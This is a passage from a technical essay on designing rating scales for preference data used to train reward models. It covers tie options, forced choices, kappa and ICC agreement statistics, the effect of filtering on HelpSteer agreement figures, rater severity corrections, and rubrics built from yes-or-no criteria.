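|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.08 |

The forced label trains the model to push the scores apart, while the tie trains it to keep them together. With the forced label, the model may therefore learn a baseless preference for the words "up to". Enough forced labels on similar pairs would cancel out, but a single tie shows that the difference is probably small.

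Forced choices also distort larger differences. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculate the distortion, assuming that raters who would have called a tie flip a coin instead. With Chen and colleagues' setting, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model then estimates a true difference of 1 as 0.77. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives the same estimate on average. Dropping the ties raises the estimate to 1.47, because the remaining votes come disproportionately from raters who saw a clear winner.

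Whether dropping ties is harmful depends on how ties arise. Davidson's rival model (1970) makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes it as a gated model, which treats whether anyone wins separately from who wins. Under Davidson's model, the votes that pick a winner still follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so a team can drop the ties without distorting the differences, though it loses the evidence that those pairs were close.

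The coin-flip assumption matters even more. If it is true, a label collected with a tie button carries twice as much Fisher information about the score difference between two equal responses as a forced choice does. If raters instead have a slight leaning that a forced choice would bring out, and that leaning follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the advantage shrinks to about 12%. Evidence from earlier projects is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues found low-confidence choices worth keeping, but in *Llama 2*, Meta's reward model did barely better than chance on the closest pairs.

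### What ties add in training

Chen and colleagues tested ties with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They added pairs of nearly equal responses to a set of pairs with a clear winner. Ordinary DPO has to treat one response in every pair as the winner, and the extra pairs made it worse at translation and summarization. Versions built on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, trained on the same mix, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on the clear pairs and stayed closer to the original language model.

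The main gain was in recognizing tied pairs. In one test on new translations, a model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs correctly identified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of tied ones. The Rao-Kupper version, trained on both kinds, correctly identified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of tied ones.

No human raters marked ties in these experiments. Chen and colleagues used automatic scores to choose the nearly equal pairs. Liu and colleagues found that a tie model improved training, but they had language models label the ties because human data were scarce. Some human raters would choose a tie because they were confused or in a hurry, so the benefit could be smaller.

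Developers differ on whether to use pairs of similar responses. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, as quoted by Chen and colleagues, the team discarded them before DPO. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on AI-generated video, trains its reward model with a tie-aware loss because ordinary Bradley-Terry often gives tied videos sizeable score differences. It sets the tie parameter to 5, which in the Rao-Kupper model means that two equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. The right value depends on the raters and the wording of the tie option, so estimating it from the labels is safer than copying it from another project.

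### Ties in chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, has collected far more ties. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), the site's rankings treated a tie as halfway between a win and a loss, which pulls the two chatbots' ratings together.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues question this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). In three datasets from the site, 30–40% of votes were draws. When the researchers left ratings unchanged after a draw, four rating systems predicted later votes slightly better, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3%. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were about equally likely whether the two chatbots' ratings were close or far apart.

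Lee, by contrast, found that closely matched chatbots tie more often. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes for a winner, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for pairs whose win rates were within ten percentage points of 50%. The two studies group the data differently, and their tie rates are so far apart that they may not count the same votes as ties. Easy questions may produce ties between any two competent chatbots, and evenly matched chatbots may also tie more often on all questions.

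Tang and colleagues' result is less of a problem for a reward model than for a ranking. Two chatbots that both give the right boiling point of water may differ greatly in ability, so their tie is poor evidence for ranking them. A reward model scores the answers rather than the chatbots, and the tie is good evidence about the answers.

Dropping ties can also make chatbots look further apart than they are. In the closest tenth of Lee's pairs, the winner's share of the votes was at most 13.3 points above 50% with ties dropped, but at most 10.5 points above when each tie counted as half a vote. By Lee's formula, detecting a difference takes 186 votes at 13.3 points and 300 at 10.5. The 186 excludes the ties a project would also collect, so the actual reduction in votes collected is smaller.

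### Uncertain raters and lazy raters

A tie button may reduce the number of questions needed. *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani and colleagues, 2016) presents CLAUS, an algorithm designed to help robots learn people's preferences from as few comparisons as possible. CLAUS accepts a third answer, treats it as a sign that the two options are nearly equal, and uses that information to choose the next question. A user study suggested that CLAUS needed fewer questions than algorithms that force a choice and was nearly as accurate. Kagrecha and colleagues cite this as evidence for three-point feedback over binary feedback.

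The result may not carry over to chatbot answers. Holladay and colleagues tested the method by asking people which of two lines was longer, where being unsure is almost the same as seeing two equal lines. They considered naming the button either "I am not sure" or "About equal", and hypothesized in their poster that the wording affects people's performance. The wording would matter much more for medical answers, because a rater can be unsure which of two answers is better even when one is dangerous and they are far from equal. The saving also depends on choosing each question based on earlier answers, which a project that labels a fixed set of pairs doesn't do.

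The usual objection to a middle option is that it encourages satisficing, survey researchers' term for settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Krosnick and Tahk's review found that a midpoint improved reliability on two-sided scales, which is some evidence against the worry. But a person who always picks the middle is very consistent, so high reliability doesn't rule out laziness. Forcing a choice turns lazy ties into random picks, which are harder to spot. A better safeguard is to mix in some pairs with an obvious winner and see who calls them ties.

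Forced choices can also look more consistent than they are. A common check is whether preferences are transitive, so that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, reports that Hui and Berberich (2017) found preferences transitive across raters when choices were forced, but not when ties were allowed. Amidei points out that chance could explain this. Someone answering at random passes the check 75% of the time with forced choices and 48% of the time with ties. Careful raters can also fail the check when ties are allowed. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a rater may call both pairs ties but still clearly prefer A to C.

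### When to force a choice

Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference makes raters choose between two responses, but it still contains ties because Wang and colleagues averaged the raters' answers and rounded the result. They removed pairs where the three closest answers differed by more than two points, so a tie occurs only when two of those three answers rate one response "slightly better" and the third rates the other "slightly better." The published dataset includes these ties, but the researchers left them out of reward model training.

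They also removed every pair that even one rater marked "neither response is valid". This keeps bad pairs out of the comparisons, but the rule gets stricter as the number of raters grows. If each rater chose that option by mistake on 5% of pairs, a project would lose 14% of its pairs with three raters and 23% with five. Requiring two such votes would remove fewer pairs by mistake.

A forced choice with a "slightly better" option works well when several people judge each pair, because a split vote shows that the responses are close. It is also simpler when raters usually lean toward one response and the training method can't use ties. A tie button is more useful when each pair gets only one label and many pairs are nearly identical, as when one model answers an easy question twice. The training loss should then include a tie term, because otherwise the project pays for tie labels and discards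 them.

Neither design lets raters say that they don't know the answer or that both responses are bad. A team that can add only one more button should choose "I can't tell" for specialist subjects, where a guess could reward a wrong answer, and "both are bad" for tasks the model often fails.

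## Measuring how consistently raters use the points

A team that adds points to a scale, whether a tie button or more levels of strength, needs to check that raters use them consistently. Raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label, can mislead here because it falls as a scale gets longer, even when the raters are no less consistent. A longer scale has more thresholds that can separate two similar impressions.

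The table shows what the earlier noise model predicts for two raters, each with a reliability of 0.8 on every scale. Kappa and weighted kappa both correct agreement for chance.

| Points | Same label | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The raters' noise is the same in all three rows, but as points are added, kappa falls and weighted kappa rises. A team could therefore make either a short or a long scale look more consistent by choosing the statistic that favors it.

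### One set of ratings on two scales

An invented example shows where the difference comes from. Two raters score the same 100 responses from 1 to 5. The rows are the first rater's scores, the columns are the second rater's, and each cell is the number of responses that got that pair of scores.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **2** | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
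| **3** | 1 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 25 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 15 |

The raters gave the same score to 48 responses, so raw agreement is 48%. Some of that would happen by chance. If the raters had used each score just as often but without reading anything, they would both have given a 1 to 10% × 10% of responses, a 2 to 20% × 20%, and so on, for a total of 22.5%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

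kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.48 − 0.225) / (1 − 0.225), or 0.33.

As *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of ratings of hospital care, points out, this formula treats scores one point apart as just as serious a disagreement as scores further apart. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily. With the usual quadratic weights, it is

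weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

In the example, 46 responses got scores one point apart and 6 got scores two points apart, so the average squared difference is (46 × 1 + 6 × 4) / 100, or 0.70. By chance it would be 2.86. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.75.

Suppose the team counts a 4 or 5 as a yes and everything else as a no. Both raters say yes to 30 responses, both say no to 50, and they disagree on 20.

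| | Five points | Two points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 48% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Collapsing the scale to two points hides 32 of the 52 disagreements, which raises raw agreement and kappa even though no rater has changed their mind about any response. It also makes the remaining 20 disagreements as large as the scale allows. In 16 of them, one rater had given a 3 and the other a 4, and these neighboring scores now count as opposites.

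The choice of weights also changes the value of kappa. Linear weights, which use the size of the difference instead of its square, give 0.57 for the five-point scores. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists rated exercises on a five-point scale, and the same ratings gave 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic ones. Because weighted kappa depends on the weights and the number of points, it is hard to interpret without knowing both. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) studied this dependence for medical ratings in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*.

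Weighted kappa rises with the number of points when noise is constant, so a small rise can mean that the raters' errors have grown. If two-point labels give 0.59, five-point labels from equally noisy raters should give about 0.75. A result of 0.65 would mean that the standard deviation of the errors had grown by about 30%. Five points would still carry more information than two in that case, because by the earlier calculation the standard deviation must grow by about 80% to cancel the gain.

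Another approach is to allow a margin of error. When people judge the same item twice, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests counting the two judgments as consistent if they are within 15 points on a 100-point scale or 1 point on a five-point scale, with no margin for a binary choice. These margins differ in strictness. In the invented table, 94% of scores are within one point of each other, but only 80% of the yes-or-no answers match. If raters with the same noise used most of a slider's length, their scores would be within 15 points about three-quarters of the time. The paper recommends margins that a team has measured on its own task over these, and measured margins would be safer for comparing scales.

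### The intraclass correlation and the spread of items

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability from numeric scores. It splits the variance in the scores into real differences between items, differences in how generous the raters are, and leftover error:

ICC for one rater = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

For the average of k raters, the last two terms are divided by k. This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement, so it counts differences in raters' generosity as noise, whereas an ordinary correlation, such as the retest figures in many surveys, is unaffected by them. The ICC is usually close to the quadratic weighted kappa, and in the invented table, where both raters are equally generous, both are 0.75.

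*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* explains that all of these chance-corrected figures, like reliability, fall when the items are more alike. In the example, halving the real variance between responses would lower the ICC from 0.75 to 0.61.

On a two-point scale, the problem appears when one answer is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 responses for harmful content. They agree that 92 are safe and 2 are harmful, and each flags 3 that the other considers safe. Raw agreement is 94%, but kappa is only 0.37, because two people who each flagged 5% of responses at random would agree 90.5% of the time. The low kappa is informative, since the raters agreed on only 2 of the 8 responses that either flagged, but it does not mean they were less careful than raters with a kappa of 0.6 on a more varied set.

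### What happens when a team selects for agreement

The agreement figures for HelpSteer2-Preference show how much the choice of labels matters. Wang and colleagues calculated quadratic weighted kappa at three stages:

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| The three closest labels for each pair, without pairs where these spread over more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that averaged out to a tie | 0.878 |

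They conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. But the filter keeps the labels that agree, so agreement will rise whether or not the raters were consistent.

If three raters ignored the responses and picked one of the six strengths at random, their weighted kappa would be zero. After the filter removed every set of labels that spread over more than two points, 28% of the pairs would be left. Using the scores from −3 to 3, the weighted kappa of the remaining labels would be 0.83, and dropping the ties would raise it to 0.86. Both figures are almost as high as the real ones.

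The real raters were clearly not guessing, since the filter removed only 10% of the HelpSteer2-Preference tasks and the unfiltered kappa is well above zero. But even the share of pairs removed is a weak check when there are many raters. If a pair has five usable labels, at least three must favor the same response, and scores favoring the same response can differ by at most two points, so the filter can't remove that pair.

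Dropping ties also raises the figure by removing pairs near the middle of the scale, which leaves the rest more spread out.

The unfiltered 0.489 is the best guide to how well one rater's label predicts another's. Filtering may still produce better training data because it removes some careless answers. A team could measure how consistent the filtered labels are by setting aside one rater's labels before filtering and comparing the filtered labels with them.

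HelpSteer3-Preference used the same filter and has a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa is lowest for the multilingual part of the dataset, at 0.857, compared with 0.896 for the general part. The multilingual preferences were also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.70 instead of 2.04. The formula then gives an average squared difference between raters of about 0.83 for the multilingual part and 0.87 for the general part. So the multilingual raters do not seem to have disagreed more, although the filter limits how far apart the labels in either part can be.

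### Does a strong preference predict what another rater will say?

If the extra points in a graded comparison carry information, other raters should be more likely to agree with a "much better" than with a "slightly better". Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser tested this on HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They set aside one rater's label for each pair of responses, kept the pairs where the remaining raters all favored the same response, and averaged the strength of those raters' preferences. Then they checked whether the withheld rater also favored that response.

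| Average strength of the other raters (1 to 3) | Withheld labels | Same response favored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The gain from low to high strength was 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3). In a larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 withheld labels, the gain was 4.2 points. Khorasani and colleagues think this supports the relevance of strength labels, but caution that it does not show the steps between strengths are equal.

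The filter weakens even this conclusion. According to NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* page, the public dataset contains up to three labels per pair. These are the labels that survived the filter. Since the filter allows a spread of at most two points, the three raters can disagree about direction only if all of them chose "slightly better". The filter therefore guaranteed the two figures of 100%.

The three raters who choose at random would produce the same pattern. After filtering, the withheld rater would agree 90% of the time in the low-strength group and 100% of the time in the other two, a gain of ten percentage points. The gain of 3.65 percentage points therefore does not show whether the extra points on the scale carry information. Repeating the test on the unfiltered labels would be much more informative. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were not filtered this way and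 did show a gap, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

Other evidence also suggests that strength labels are more than noise. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' separate helpfulness scores. Strong preferences went with a difference of 3 or 4 points in 93% of cases. This evidence is weakened because the same annotators scored both responses just before comparing them and could simply have kept their answers consistent.

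The noise model gives a rough estimate of how much information the extra points add. An unfiltered weighted kappa of 0.489 on a six-point scale corresponds to a reliability of about 0.52 before rounding. At that reliability, a label with both direction and strength carries about 0.48 bits of information about the difference in quality, and a label with only direction carries about 0.29. The estimate assumes that raters base direction and strength on the same impression, and the filtered data cannot confirm that assumption.

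### Changing the range without changing the points

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The items came from six tasks, such as judging summaries, toxic statements and chatbot answers. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of all twelve raters was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale.

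The raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study varied the range of the numbers rather than the number of points. A 4.5 out of 5, a 9 out of 10 and a 90 out of 100 are the same answer. These results therefore don't show that six points are as good as 101. For the chatbot answers, the instructions allowed one decimal place, which turns the 0-to-5 scale into a 51-point scale.

The ICCs are also high because they describe the average of twelve people's ratings. Calculating backwards from the formula, I get single-rater ICCs of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. These differ more between ranges, but they don't steadily rise or fall with the length of the range, since 0 to 10 had the lowest. Most of the dip came from the six men, whose group ICC fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while the women's barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. With so few people, the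 habits of one or two could explain the dip.

The most reliable range also varied between tasks. The panel was most reliable from 0 to 5 on chatbot answers (0.899, against 0.862 from 0 to 100), but from 0 to 100 on summaries (0.963, against 0.930). The 0.899 for chatbot answers corresponds to only about 0.43 for one rater, so a project that collects one score per answer should expect reliability closer to 0.43 than to the whole panel's 0.957.

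### Strict, cautious and extreme raters

Some disagreement comes from raters' stable habits, which a team can measure and partly remove. A strict rater's thresholds are all higher than other raters'. A cautious rater's outer thresholds are far from the middle, so they give mostly 2s, 3s and 4s, while a rater with an extreme style gives mostly 1s and 5s.

Agreement statistics alone can't separate raters' habits from random error. Suppose one rater spreads scores evenly from 2 to 5 and a stricter colleague always gives one point less. Their weighted kappa is 0.71, close to the 0.75 of the raters in the invented table. Adding one point to the stricter rater's scores would make the two raters agree perfectly, but random errors can't be corrected this way.

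A many-facet Rasch model estimates these habits along with quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies it to ratings of summaries, the chance of each score compared with the next one down is given by

log(chance of c + 1 / chance of c) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold c

Severity describes the rater, and difficulty describes the aspect being rated, such as coherence. For example, a summary might have a quality of 1, the aspect a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 a value of 0.5. A rater of average severity (0) choosing between those two scores would then give a 4 about 62% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 would do so 38% of the time. The model can estimate severity only if raters' work overlaps, either directly or through other raters.

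The estimated thresholds also help show whether a scale has too many points. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses the model for hate speech ratings, checks whether the thresholds are in ascending order. If the threshold between 3 and 4 is lower than the one between 2 and 3, a 3 is not the most likely rating at any level of quality. Raters may not be treating it as a separate level, and the team could try merging it with a neighboring point or rewriting its definition.

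This basic model moves all of a rater's thresholds together, so it corrects for strictness but not for a cautious or extreme style. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews versions that also account for response style and differences in consistency. It also notes that severity can drift during a long session and that earlier items can affect later scores.

A simpler correction gives each rater an offset and a slope. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of mental health questions judged by clinicians, adds both to a Bradley-Terry model. It estimates them together with the answers' scores, discourages extreme values, and leaves them out when calculating the final preferences. *PEBS* (2026) addresses raters who compress, stretch or shift their scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on the pooled scores fits an average rater, who may not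 resemble any real rater.

*PEBS* corrects each rater by shrinkage, which means trusting a rater's apparent habits less when there are few labels to judge them by. In its simplest form, for an offset,

correction = (rater's average − overall average) × n / (n + m)

where n is the number of labels from that rater and m is the variance of one rater's scores divided by the variance of the offsets between raters. If those variances are 1.4 and 0.25, m is 5.6. The team would remove 64% of the apparent offset for a rater with 10 labels, and 95% for one with 100.

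Correcting for raters' strictness is safe only if they get similar sets of responses, preferably assigned at random. A rater who gets the worst responses will have a low average without being strict, and the correction would erase a real difference in quality. The correction can also erase a difference in values if one group of raters objects to something that others accept.

How much correction ratings need depends on the form of feedback. In comparisons, a rater's strictness hardly matters because the same person judges both responses. If the comparison is graded, a rater's habit of choosing cautious or extreme points still changes how strong the recorded preference is, but not which response wins. On a two-point absolute scale, this habit has no effect because there are no outer points to use or avoid. However, strictness does more harm on that scale, and no later correction can recover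 the differences between responses that it hides.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Even a single rater may find more than one answer to a contested question reasonable. A sarcastic reply might be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a rater who accepts both readings may rate it differently the next day without being careless.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish the label a rater picks from the set of labels the rater would accept. If half of all raters call a reply toxic, half may accept only "yes" and the other half only "no", or everyone may accept both and pick one at random. Kappa is the same in both cases, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish them, even if nobody makes a mistake.

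They suggest either adding a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable, or letting raters select every label they would accept. In simulations of choosing an AI system to replace human raters, one rating per item with the extra option worked as well as three ratings without it. A large share of the simulated items were ambiguous, so the option would probably save fewer ratings on clearer tasks. In a test with real toxicity ratings, existing methods chose an AI judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the best choice. However, the researchers had to assume how often people who picked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

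A rater using a five-point scale might accept either a 3 or a 4 for an item, or anything from 2 to 5. Adding more levels of quality doesn't solve this problem, because there are 15 such ranges, including single scores. It is easier to keep the five points and ask raters to mark every score they would accept on a sample of items. If most disagreements fall within the ranges they mark, clearer guidelines will help more than stricter raters.

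## Combining several coarse labels instead of using a finer scale

A two-point scale can produce fine distinctions if a project collects several labels for each response. Ten yes-or-no answers, for example, have eleven possible totals. The extra labels can come from more raters or from more questions to the same rater. Adding raters usually costs more than using a finer scale, because each rater has to read the whole response. Adding questions is cheaper, but a rater who misreads the response may get several answers wrong at once.

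### How reliability grows with the number of labels

In 1910, the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for the reliability of an average. If any two labels for the same response correlate at r, the average of k labels has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose a rater answers five yes-or-no questions about one of the egg answers, such as whether it gives a time limit, and each of the five labels has a reliability of 0.4. Their combined reliability is 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or 0.77. Five more questions of the same kind would raise it only to 0.87.

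*PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing for AI systems, uses the formula to decide how many raters to hire. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at r = 0.39, so the average of eight ratings has a reliability of 0.84. A reliability of 0.75 requires 3 × (1 − r) / r raters, rounded up, which is five here.

The formula assumes that the labels are interchangeable and their errors independent. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treats the formula's result as an upper bound for a panel of five AI judges, because the judges differ from one another.

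Errors are especially unlikely to be independent when one person answers all the questions. Suppose that 0.3 of the 0.4 correlation between the five answers comes from the response's quality, and 0.1 comes from mistakes that affect every answer, such as skipping a paragraph. The formula still gives 0.77, but only 0.58 of the variance in the average comes from quality, and the remaining 0.19 of the 0.77 comes from the shared mistakes.

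### How many raters replace a finer scale

The squared correlation between a set of labels and the true quality is the share of the variance in quality that the labels explain. It therefore gives an exchange rate between raters and points. For raters with a reliability of 0.5, the calculation has four steps:

1. A five-point label keeps 92% of the variance in a rater's impressions after rounding, so it explains 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 of the variance in quality.
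2. A yes-or-no label keeps 64%, so it explains 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32.
3. If the threshold is at the average, two raters' yes-or-no labels correlate at (2/π) × arcsin(reliability), with the angle in radians. This gives 0.33.
4. The average of k yes-or-no labels explains k × 0.32 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.33). For two labels, that is 0.48.

Two yes-or-no labels from different raters are therefore about as good as one five-point label. If the reliability is 0.8, the figures in the first three steps become 0.74, 0.51 and 0.59, and matching one five-point label takes four yes-or-no labels.

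| Labels for each response | Variance explained, reliability 0.5 | Variance explained, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no label | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Two yes-or-no labels | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Three yes-or-no labels | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Four yes-or-no labels | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| One five-point label | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| One slider label | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Several yes-or-no labels are a weaker substitute for a finer scale when raters are consistent, because the raters mostly give the same answer and each extra label adds little. One remedy is to give each rater a different threshold. If four raters with a reliability of 0.8 each answered a question at one of the four thresholds of the five-point scale ("Is it at least a 2?", "Is it at least a 3?" and so on), the total would explain about 0.77 of the variance instead of 0.74. The gain would be larger for very good and very bad responses, because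 everyone gives those the same answer at a single middle threshold.

Real ratings show a similar tradeoff between the number of labels and the fineness of the scale. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated forecasters' written reasoning on a five-point scale, and two raters' scores correlated at 0.33 on average. When the researchers merged the five points into three, the correlation fell to 0.26, and with two points it fell to 0.15. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take three two-point labels to match the reliability of one five-point label. The noise model predicts a smaller drop for two points, to about 0.23. Differences in strictness between raters, or a cutoff far from the average score, could explain the rest of the drop.

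In the earlier example, a paid rater took 3 minutes to read a response and answer yes or no, or 3 minutes 10 seconds to read it and rate it on a five-point scale. Matching one five-point label takes two yes-or-no labels (6 minutes) at a reliability of 0.5 and four (12 minutes) at 0.8. Using two yes-or-no labels would save time only if the five-point scale more than doubled the time per response, a far larger increase than any of the timing studies found.

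Having several raters also lets a project outvote a careless one, balance strict raters against generous ones, and see where people disagree. A project that wants three raters for these reasons still gains from a finer scale. At a reliability of 0.5, three five-point labels explain about 72% of the variance in quality, compared with 57% for three yes-or-no labels.

### Splitting one grade into yes-or-no criteria

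When one rater answers several questions about a response, nobody has to be paid to read it again. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides rubrics, or written lists of criteria for judging a response, into three kinds. Holistic rubrics ask for one overall judgement, analytic rubrics score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics ask only yes-or-no questions. An atomic rubric for the egg question might ask whether the response gives a time limit, whether the limit is a week or less, and whether it says how soon to refrigerate the eggs. Response A passes all three and Response B passes none. The labels for separate steps in math solutions divide up a judgement in a similar way.

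OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to medical advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria for it, about ten per conversation, according to the rubric survey by Chen and colleagues. The average scores of leading models doubled within a year, but a single average grade would have hidden that their worst-case scores were a third lower and that they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

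*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026) tested whether grading each criterion separately works better than giving one overall grade, using the same responses for both. Sixteen language models replied to 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. One of them, GPT-5.2, also wrote roughly 13 criteria for each conversation, and three AI judges from different companies graded the replies. In one version, each judge read the criteria as guidance and gave a single score from 1 to 10. In the other, each judge answered yes or no to every criterion, and a model's score was the percentage of criteria its replies met.

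| Grading method | Models with the same rank from the two judges who differed most | Average gap between neighboring models, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One score from 1 to 10 | 7 of 16 | 2.24 |
| All yes-or-no criteria | 14 of 16 | 2.22 |
| Yes-or-no criteria after filtering | 16 of 16 | 3.26 |

The top two rows show that splitting the grade into criteria made the judges' rankings more alike, although they were already very similar with single scores (average rank correlation 0.986). Splitting the grade did not separate the models any better.

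The filtered results are less convincing. Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed 35% of the criteria, including any that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. This rule discards evidence against the overall ranking, so it makes agreement more likely. They also removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed. Since scores are percentages, this widens all the gaps without adding information. The gaps grew by 47%, and would have grown by 54% if every removed criterion had been of this kind.

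The evidence from human graders is mixed. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers used yes-or-no criteria to grade AI answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. They agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements, with a kappa of 0.82. But exam answers are easier to check than advice, and the reviewers did not give each answer a single overall grade as well, so the study doesn't show whether using separate criteria improved agreement.

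Medical training provides more direct comparisons. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, examiners used a task checklist, a nine-item competency scale and one overall rating. The checklist was the least reliable. Across 144 assessments, its correlation with the overall rating was only 0.19, compared with 0.85 for the competency scale. Checklists also did badly in the earlier experiment with lawyers.

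By contrast, *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found the checklist more reliable than the overall rating when 45 physicians performed heart ultrasounds. The paper suggests that scoring each checklist item on five points instead of the usual two may have helped. It also points out that an overall rating takes less time, so a program could use the time saved to add raters or cases.

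These results don't support replacing every grade with a checklist. *Autorubric* (2026), a toolkit for grading with rubrics, recommends yes-or-no criteria where there is a clear threshold and graded ones where there are differences of degree. "Does the answer give the correct dose?" suits a yes or no, but "Is the explanation clear?" probably needs a scale with more points.

Yes-or-no criteria can also rebuild a graded scale if each is harder to meet than the last. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, judged search results on five criteria, ranging from being on the right topic to covering it in depth. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

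chance of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(discrimination × (quality − difficulty)))

A question's difficulty is the level of quality at which half the answers are yes, and its discrimination is how sharply the chance of a yes rises around that level. In their results, a document with a 50% chance of directly answering the query had a 98% chance of being on topic and a 9% chance of covering the topic in depth.

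Five criteria still leave many documents tied. Schmidt and colleagues separated them by having a language model compare the documents for each query, and used the criteria to put all the queries on a common scale. This raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. Their method is a more elaborate version of asking raters to compare two responses and say whether each is acceptable.

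### Weights and missing criteria

A rubric turns one hard question into several easier ones, but somebody still has to decide how much each criterion counts. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher if all criteria count equally. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem because they reward the same feature several times.

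Yang and colleagues had a language model pick the more important of two criteria at a time, then calculated weights to fit its choices. On six collections of response pairs, the weighted scores identified the preferred response 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. The researchers chose two settings separately for each collection, so the gains could be smaller on new data. Asking the model directly for numerical weights helped less, and on two collections it did worse than equal weights. The choice between asking for scores and asking for comparisons therefore arises in setting weights as well as in grading responses.

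In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to conflict with the earlier one on the value of weights. When they changed only how they combined the judgements across criteria, accuracy moved by between −1.7 and +0.3 percentage points. But their starting point already gave each criterion an importance score from 1 to 5, so both results make sense if rough weights help and refining them adds little.

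Missing criteria are harder to fix because changing the weights cannot add them. Qian and colleagues found that rubrics written by a language model covered only 41% to 57% of the criteria that experts wrote for the same tasks, depending on the method and which model judged the matches.

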